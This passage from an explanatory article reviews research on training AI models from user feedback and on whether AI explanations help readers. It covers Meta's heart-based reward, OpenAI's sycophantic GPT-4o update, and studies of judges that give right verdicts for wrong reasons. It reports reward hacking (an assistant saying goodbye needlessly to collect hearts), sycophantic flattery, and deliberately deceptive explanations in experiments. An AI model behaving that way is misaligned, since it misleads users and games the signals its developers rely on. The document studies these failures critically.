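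The predictions were accurate for groups of users. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They gave the hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to one of the three versions:

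| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The smaller increase is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one person can send many.

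The last column shows a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts started ending conversations for no reason. A model trained on hearts replied to one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

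The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this had little effect, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Little of this concerns accuracy. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would probably stop the needless goodbyes, but the model could still give wrong answers that sound warm and helpful.

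### Thumbs ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

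OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT models learn from several reward signals at once and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company adds that users' feedback can favor agreeable responses and that this probably amplified the shift.

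It is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI lists them as one cause among several. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams that investigated found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions a test that would settle the question, such as training the same update without the ratings. The company went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had in effect called sycophantic too. The first statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so they may also have influenced the March version, but neither statement says so.

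User approval also counted in the tests that might have caught the problem. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs ratings will do well on a test that counts them, as the update did. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

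In its first statement, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the tests were more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version than to the alternatives, so a measure based on return visits would have favored that version too. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant, so hearts have the same weakness.

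For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

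User preferences still had a role in GPT-5. A router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each question. OpenAI trains it on when users switch models, how often they prefer each response, and measured correctness. Like the FeedbackQA reranker, the router chooses between sources of answers without changing what they write. Training it on preferences can't make either model more flattering, but the router could learn to send more questions to whichever model flatters more.

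## One model that explains and rates

The FeedbackQA model that writes explanations is built on BART, like the rating-only reranker. BART's encoder reads the question and a candidate passage, and its decoder writes an explanation. A small extra network then predicts the rating from the decoder's last hidden states, the internal numbers it has computed by the end of the explanation. Li and colleagues reorder the passages by predicted rating and show the explanations to the reader.

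Because the rating comes second, the explanation can influence it. If the decoder has just written that a passage leaves out the pandemic visa, "bad" should become more likely. But this order doesn't make the explanation faithful, because the hidden states also carry information directly from the question and passage, so the network could predict the rating well without using the explanation. Li and colleagues didn't check for this, for example by swapping in a different explanation to see whether the rating changed.

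### Accuracy with and without an explanation

Li and colleagues compared the two versions on the validation questions. The scores are precision at 1 in percent:

| Reranker | BERT system | BART system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.75 | 68.73 |
| Explains, then rates | 68.68 | 69.86 |
| Rates only | 68.91 | 70.70 |

Both versions improved on the systems without feedback. The version that explained first scored lower than the one that rated directly, by 0.23 points with the BERT system and 0.84 with the BART system. Li and colleagues conjecture that learning to rate through explanations is harder than learning to rate directly when there is little feedback. They report no significance test for the difference, and the smaller gap could easily be chance.

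Each overall score is a plain average of the scores for the five sources. With the BART system, more than half of the gap comes from the Canadian questions, for which there was no feedback. The explaining version scored 84.20 on them, worse than using no reranker (85.75), while the rating-only version scored 86.84. On the Australian and American questions, the explaining version was slightly ahead. Perhaps it learned more about the particular sources and less about what makes a good answer in general. This is only a guess, because the explaining version raised the BERT system's Canadian score from 81.49 to 83.72.

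How the training data combines votes and reasons may also have made the task harder. The target rating is the proportion of workers' votes for each rating of a passage, but each written reason comes from one worker. Suppose one worker calls a passage excellent and two call it bad. When the model trains on the first worker's reason, it has to write praise and then predict a rating that is mostly "bad". This could teach it to give its explanation less weight.

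The validation results also lack the control reranker, so it is unclear whether the explaining version would have beaten it. The explaining version added 1.13 points to the BART system on the validation questions, and the control added 0.91 on the test questions without any feedback.

### The reader test

To test whether the explanations help people, Li and colleagues took 60 feedback items held back from training and asked crowdworkers to grade each passage as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These grades correspond to the original ratings, except that "good" and "could be improved" are merged into "partially correct".

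Some workers saw only the question and passage. Others also saw either the model's explanation, a human-written reason, or a summary of the passage from a separate summarization model. Many human-written reasons summarize the passage, so the researchers included the summary to test whether an ordinary one would be as useful. Each condition had its own workers, two of whom graded each item.

Accuracy is how often the grades matched the original rating. Agreement is the Spearman correlation between the two workers' grades, which is 1 if both workers rank the passages in the same order and about 0 if their grades are unrelated.

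| Shown with the passage | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.17% | 0.31 |
| Summary | 74.17% | 0.30 |
| Model's explanation | 81.67% | 0.71 |
| Human-written reason | 88.33% | 0.80 |

Each accuracy figure is based on 120 judgements. Workers gave 98 correct grades when they saw the model's explanations and 83 when they saw nothing extra, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 23 points for this gain, and from about −3 to 18 points for the 7.5-point gain over the summary.

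The judgements aren't fully independent, because two workers graded each item. If one condition had more careful workers, the difference could also be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. However, every condition used the same 60 items, which makes the comparison more precise. The gain over no explanation is probably real, but the gain over a summary is uncertain. The difference in agreement is clearer, since with 60 items a rise from about 0.3 to 0.7 is unlikely to be chance.

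### Copying the verdict

The explanations often contain the verdict. For example, the explanation for the World Health Organization's passage on gloves begins "This answer is excellent" and ends by calling it a great answer. A reader can copy that verdict without thinking about the passage, and two readers who do this will agree with each other.

The choice of reference worsens this problem, because the model had learned to write the kind of reason that goes with the original workers' ratings. The same workers wrote the human reasons, so the 88.33% score for those reasons partly measures how easily a reader can guess someone's rating from that person's comments.

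The summaries don't control for this because they contain no verdict. The summary of the gloves passage mentions that the organization has issued guidance but leaves out what it recommends. A better control would have shown workers the model's rating without an explanation. If the rating alone had helped them just as much, the benefit would have come from the model's accuracy and not from its reasons.

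An experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, included a control of this kind. They showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, along with its certainty, and let them open two documents of evidence for each claim. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the system's certainty. For each claim, people chose either to use the verdict or to do more research:

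| Shown with the verdict and certainty | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. The reasons neither noticeably misled people nor helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Readers in the FeedbackQA test could also check the passage, so a rating alone might have helped them about as much as the explanation did. The comparison isn't exact, because FeedbackQA's readers had to choose a grade and couldn't ask for more research.

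The reasons did affect how much people read. In the group without reasons, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups.

Reasons can have more influence when people have nothing to check them against. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people how true they thought news headlines or trivia statements were, before and after feedback from an AI system. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. Wrong verdicts on headlines changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason, although reasons that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing.

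The trivia results are less reliable. In one published example, the supposedly deceptive feedback is that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, which is true.

### When the explanation is wrong

Li and colleagues report only average accuracy, so it isn't clear whether readers did worse when the model's explanation was wrong. Their warning that explanations can make readers agree on the wrong answer comes from two earlier studies, which both separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

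*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or chose answers to questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and was 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's choice tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

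The other study had a more encouraging result. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to accept or reject 40 answers from a question-answering system, half of them wrong. People who heard the answer and the system's confidence made the right decision 68.1% of the time and accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Those figures were 75.6% and 34% when they also heard the Wikipedia sentence the answer came from.

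González and colleagues suggest that explanations helped here because they gave people new information, whereas highlighting a review only marks words already on the screen. But the evidence could also mislead. The system gave Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a sentence about his life that didn't mention adoption. Such plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60% to 65% of people's errors. A judge trained on FeedbackQA could help in these cases, because in many of the written reasons it learns from, people note that a passage is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question.

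A judge can also be wrong, however. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims that were written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table gives people's accuracy, separated by whether that verdict was right:

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
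|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. The FeedbackQA test provides only averages like these, which don't show the fall from 49% to 35% when ChatGPT was wrong. People would have been right 78% of the time if they had always copied ChatGPT. The explanation's main advantage over the passages was speed, since people took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

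These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a judge has to be before its explanations are more useful than passages. A right explanation gained 8 points over the passages (87 against 79), and a wrong one lost 19 (35 against 54). If p is the share of explanations with the right verdict, the gains and losses balance when:

8 × p = 19 × (1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.70. With only 16 people in each condition, the true figure could be quite different, and people may trust a judge less once they have seen it make mistakes. The same calculation gives only 0.35 when the comparison is with no help at all. Li and colleagues don't report how often their judge's own rating matched the workers' ratings, so there is no equivalent estimate for FeedbackQA.

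When people in Si and colleagues' study overruled a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed it. Training a judge to write more coherent explanations could remove this clue, and readers might catch fewer of its mistakes unless the training also made its verdicts more accurate.

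### Explanations that only defend an answer

Unlike FeedbackQA's judge, an answering model usually gives only reasons that support its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help. People relied more on the chatbot's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers but reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

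A second model doesn't solve this if it also defends the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation. The researchers made 30% of the facts wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The third group expected a different AI to explain whether each answer was right, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected.

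People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 80.8% with the explanation, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 85.7% with the article. Combined with the acceptance rates, these figures imply that people caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 81% with the paragraphs and 74% with the article. People with the explanation accepted nearly all the right answers, which largely offset the wrong ones they missed. They also couldn't see the article, which put them in a worse position than the readers in FeedbackQA.

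One possible remedy is to give arguments on both sides. In Si and colleagues' study, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. Overall accuracy comes to about 69%, below the 74% for ordinary explanations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried the same remedy on difficult science and mathematics problems. They also tested reasoning traces, the text that some models generate while working toward an answer. Each condition had 25 people, who judged eight answers, four of them wrong:

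| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a sharper contrast than their figures support. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw the two-sided explanation. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, a difference of seven points could be chance.

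People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its usefulness. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 56.5%, even though they judged answers slightly more accurately with the trace. Using AI models as readers may not help either. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations made AI judges accept more answers, both right and wrong, with no clear improvement on average in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

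### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show people the evidence a judge found without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. With help from an AI fact-checker, their raters checked sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

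Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not significant.

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than they would have alone. A verdict without reasoning or a confidence score did no significant harm. This suggests reasons can make people more likely to follow a wrong verdict, even when they are free to do their own research.

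In a later round, after raters had practiced, the evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. On those sentences, they were less accurate when they saw the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than when they worked alone. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

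## Comparing a model's reasons with people's reasons

Testing explanations on readers requires new participants for every judge. Researchers who have a dataset of written reasons can run a cheaper check by comparing the judge's reasons with the ones people gave for the same answers. This can reveal a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, but it doesn't directly measure usefulness or faithfulness.

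### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Suppose a judge finds the important difference between two answers in 60% of cases and guesses at random in the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

Choosing by a cue such as length can be more accurate than guessing at random. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected people's preferences and written reasons in seven languages. When people preferred one answer, they chose the longer one about 60% of the time. A judge that found the important difference in only half of the cases, and chose the longer answer in the rest, could therefore reach about 80% accuracy.

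Because the answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, developers often remove these questions from mathematical training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers can't do the same for a judge whose task is to choose between two answers.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues measured how often model judges reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of long human assessments, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human ones. Among right verdicts, the critique was flawed 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for RM-R1, a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters. On a set of mathematics problems, models very rarely reached the right answer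 through a flawed solution.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers define a flawed reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used HelpSteer3, but their rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12.4%, less than half as high. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the human reviews of each pair into one reference reason, then check whether the judge had identified the decisive points. Wang and colleagues' similarity score also falls when a judge adds main arguments that the person didn't make.

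These are some of Lai and colleagues' results:

| Judge | Right verdicts | Share of these with flawed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's low rate of flawed reasons means little, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and did the checking. The last two rows are more informative. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B gave flawed reasons much more often.

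Lai and colleagues then used each of these two judges as the reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. With Qwen3-14B, the trained model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions. With RRM-32B, its average score collapsed even though its reward kept rising. The judges' verdict accuracy did not predict this collapse, but their reasons may not explain it either, because the judges also differ in other ways.

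Models usually gave fewer flawed reasons when they reasoned at length before judging. GPT-5's rate of flawed reasons was 20.5% without thinking and 11.7% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, with 24.9% without thinking and 29.5% with it.

### Rationale consistency

A judge's reasons can also be partly right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed rationale consistency, which gives partial credit for such reasons. This group, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, is different from the one that studied flawed critiques.

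The Qwen team took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, split equally among code, science, general and multilingual requests. For each pair, GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments into a checklist of three to seven separate points. The judge listed its own reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model matched the judge's reasons to the checklist and scored each match from 0 (the judge missed the point) to 1 (the judge fully made it).

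The matching model can use each of the judge's reasons only once. Otherwise, a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could earn credit for several points. For each pair of answers:

score = highest possible total of match scores ÷ number of points on the checklist

Rationale consistency is the average of these scores over all pairs.

In one example, a user asked for ads for "Tips", with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. The human verdict favored answer B. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose B too, but their reasons differed:

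| Point on the human checklist | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters, counting hashtags | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Score | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |

o3-mini praised B for its emojis, its clearly labeled options and its heading, which promised ads of under 100 characters. It didn't check whether the ads kept that promise. o3 compared the ads with the limit and noticed the missing name.

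The checklist is open to dispute, though, because whether hashtags suit an ad is partly a matter of taste. The complaint about length also depends on the hashtags, since three of A's four ads exceed the 100-character limit with them, but all four are under it without them. A judge that found hashtags acceptable could reasonably miss two of the four points.

o3-mini reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The Qwen team call cases like this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in the example suggests pretence.

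### What a score of 0.4 means

The Qwen team tested 19 models released over roughly the previous year, and the best scored about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Some models with similar verdict accuracy differed widely on this measure. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash came close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but scored substantially lower on rationale consistency.

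A perfect score isn't a realistic target, so a score of 0.4 may be better than it sounds. The checklists combine comments from several annotators, so even a careful person working alone would probably miss some of the points. The researchers also limited judges to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, which can't fully match a checklist of seven. The paper doesn't report how much of the checklist one annotator recovers alone, which would be a useful comparison.

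The scores also depend on the model that does the matching. When the Qwen team replaced their usual matching model, a version of Qwen, with DeepSeek-R1, the new scores were almost perfectly correlated with the old ones (R² = 0.983). The rankings are therefore unlikely to be specific to one matching model. This doesn't show that the matches are correct, since both models could make the same mistakes. The researchers read 93 of the checklists and found them true to the annotators' comments, but they don't report a human check of the matching.

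The measure ranked the models similarly on HelpSteer3 and on 207 pairs of creative writing assessed by different annotators, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between the two rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place on the creative writing, so the measure also picks up differences between subjects.

Mikhailov and colleagues measured overlap differently, using software that estimates whether one text implies another. They scored how far the reasons given by 12 judges implied what a person had written. The average was between 36 and 39 out of 100 when the judge's verdict matched the person's and between 21 and 23 when it didn't. These scores aren't directly comparable with rationale consistency, but they also show that judges leave out much of what people mention, even when both reach the same verdict.

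Checking whether a judge's reasons support its own verdict is simpler, but it catches few mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the judges' reasons and asked which answer each judge had chosen. When the verdict was wrong, people could still identify it from 87% of the reasons, because the reasons coherently supported the wrong answer.

### How verdict-only training changes the reasons

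The Qwen team used GRPO to train a judge on HelpSteer3, rewarding only its verdicts. The judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108. On the creative writing pairs, which it was not trained on, it fell from 0.2385 to 0.1677. During training, its verdicts were about as accurate as those of a second judge whose reward also depended on its reasons, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would not have noticed the decline.

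To see what had changed, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it to the other, increased the most, from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Comments about style alone and claims that nobody could check also became more common.

The Qwen team's explanation is that finding exactly where an answer goes wrong takes effort, and training on verdicts alone doesn't reward that effort if an easier cue leads to the same verdict. The judge can then choose a winner first and praise it afterwards.

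Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their judges' vocabulary. A judge trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while one also trained on human critiques used 4,436. The verdict-only judge more often used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", and the other more often used "incorrect" and "unusable". Because both judges were trained, the comparison doesn't show whether verdict-only training narrowed the vocabulary or the human critiques widened it.

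The fall in rationale consistency may partly reflect how the Qwen team built the checklists. They told GPT-5 to keep only faults, so a judge that switches from criticizing the loser to praising the winner tends to lose points even if it noticed the same difference.

This seems to have happened in one of their examples, where a user wanted a list of moves for a video game character. One point on the checklist was that answer B left out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge got credit for this point by noting that A included the section. After verdict-only training, it wrote that A "includes all required sections" and got no credit.

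Even so, praise for one answer is less useful to a reader than a comparison, because the reader doesn't learn what is wrong with the other answer. The creative writing checklists differed in that they kept some points of praise, but the score fell there too.

Lai and colleagues' results suggest that the effect varies between models. After verdict-only training, the share of right verdicts with flawed reasons on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model but fell from 45.8% to 44.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On two other benchmarks, it rose by about nine points for the larger model and one or two for the smaller one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for those two benchmarks from the correct verdicts alone, so these results measure agreement with Gemini's reasons, not people's.

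### Asking a model whether a reason is sound

Comparing reasons with human ones requires human ones, which are expensive. A cheaper method is to show a language model the two answers and the critique, and ask whether the critique is accurate. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 49 critiques that a judge had written about answers in HelpSteer3. They labeled each critique by hand as correct or incorrect, then counted how often each method agreed with their labels:

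| Checking model | Asked directly | Overlap with the main human arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Measuring overlap worked better than checking critiques directly with all three models, and it helped weaker models more. This makes sense because a model that checks a critique directly has to find the errors in the answers itself, which is as hard as judging the answers. A model that measures overlap only has to recognize when two people, or a person and a judge, have made the same point.

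GPT-4o mini did much worse than a coin toss when asked directly. It may have approved nearly every critique in a sample where most were flawed. If so, a checker that rejected every critique would have agreed with about 36 of the 49 labels. That would equal the scores of GPT-4o mini using overlap and Gemini when asked directly. Wang and colleagues don't report how many critiques they labeled correct, so it is hard to tell how much skill these scores reflect.

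The sample is also small and comes from a single dataset. The labels might favor overlap if the people who assigned them had read the human critiques first. The test is weak evidence that overlap is generally better, though the gap of 18 critiques for GPT-5 mini is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### When people leave out a valid reason

All these measures treat the human reasons as the standard, but a person rarely writes down everything that is good or bad about an answer. A judge may miss a person's reason and give an equally good one instead. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that the human reasons in their data may omit valid justifications, and only one person annotated each comparison.

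A missing reason, like a disagreement between annotators, may reflect an error or just a difference in taste. A judge that overlooks a false date has made a mistake, but one that doesn't mention an answer's length may not treat length as a fault. Rationale consistency gives both omissions equal weight.

A score that counts how many of the human reasons a judge gives doesn't penalize extra reasons, so a judge that gives all the human reasons and adds a valid one of its own can still get full marks. But when researchers limit the number of reasons, the extra one may take the place of a human reason. The similarity score that Wang and colleagues prefer does penalize extra main arguments, valid or not.

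Overlap can also be too generous, because a reason may resemble a human one and still rest on unsupported claims, as Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification*. They scored reasons without human references, by checking whether the claims were supported, covered the important issues and justified the verdict. When they used these scores to select training examples for a judge, the judge's overlap with the Qwen team's checklists rose from 0.2059 to 0.2624, on a version of the measure that also rewards putting the matching reasons first. This suggests that the two standards agree to some extent, although a language model decided which issues were important.

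Researchers can avoid the problem of unwritten reasons by planting an error themselves. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. A judge's reason counts as correct only if it identifies that error, so a general remark that the other answer is more accurate does not count. Nor does a reason that identifies a different, genuine error. The method works well for factual errors but less well for tone or clarity, where there may be no single error to plant.

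Sun and colleagues ran another test that doesn't depend on human reasons. They made a small edit to one answer so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. Before any of their training, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B repeated, in 34.0% of about 1,000 pairs, a claim that the edit had made false. One based on Qwen3-8B did so in 30.5%.

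## Rewarding the verdict and the reason together

A judge's reward can also include a score for its reasons. In 2026 several groups trained judges by rewarding a right verdict more when its reasons resembled those people had written. Their formulas differ mainly in how much they reward a right verdict with bad reasons.

### Three reward rules

The Qwen team, which proposed rationale consistency, multiplies a score for the verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by a score for the reasons. The reason score is average precision, which depends on the order in which the judge lists its reasons. For each reason that matches a point on the human checklist, the calculation takes the share of matching reasons up to that place in the list. Then:

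reason score = sum of these shares ÷ number of points on the checklist

reward = verdict score × reason score

Suppose the checklist has four points and the judge lists four reasons, three of which match. If the matching reasons come first, each share is 1 and the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If they come last, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is 0.48. The scoring therefore rewards the judge for starting with the reasons people are most likely to give.

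In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues propose RM-NLHF, which gives the judge a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever its reasons. A right verdict also gets a fixed bonus, λ, if the judge's reasons match the human ones with an F1 score above 0.5. GPT-5 mini picks out the main arguments in the judge's critique and in the human one, then computes the score. It is high only if most of the judge's arguments match human ones and most of the human arguments appear in the judge's critique.

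EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues (a different group from FeedbackQA's), grades the bonus. One model writes up to five key points that a good critique of the two answers should make, and another labels each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With m points matched, u missing and e misstated:

q = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

reward for a right verdict = 1 + λq, where λ is 0.5

A misstated point counts twice in the denominator and a missing point once. If a critique matches three of four points, q is 6/7 (about 0.86) when the fourth is missing and 6/8 (0.75) when it is misstated. The judge therefore scores higher by leaving out a doubtful point than by getting it wrong.

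An invented example shows how the rules differ. Two answers give a packing list for a winter hike, and people preferred answer A. They made four points: B forgets a map, B recommends cotton clothing, B lists 14 items when the user asked for ten, and A forgets spare batteries. A judge writes three assessments:

- It chooses A, gives the first three points in order, and adds that A has clearer headings.
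- It chooses A because A is friendly, well organized, detailed and easy to read.
- It gives the same reasons as in the first assessment but chooses B.

The table gives the rewards, with λ set to 0.5 for both bonus rules and all four points counted as main arguments:

| Assessment | Verdict only | Product | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good reasons | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.43 |
| Right, bad reasons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
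| Wrong, good reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these three assessments form a GRPO group, the one with the right verdict but bad reasons scores 0.33 above the group average when only the verdict is rewarded. It still scores above average under the bonus rules, by 0.17 with RM-NLHF and 0.19 with EnGRICH, so training makes its empty praise more likely. Under the product rule it scores 0.25 below average, so training makes it less likely.

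The bonus rules discourage bad reasons mainly when every verdict in the group is right. The rewards then differ only in the bonus, and rewarding the verdict alone would give the judge no training signal. In such groups, the size of RM-NLHF's bonus, set by λ, has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels λ. EnGRICH skips that division, so its λ still matters.

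### Results of the product rule

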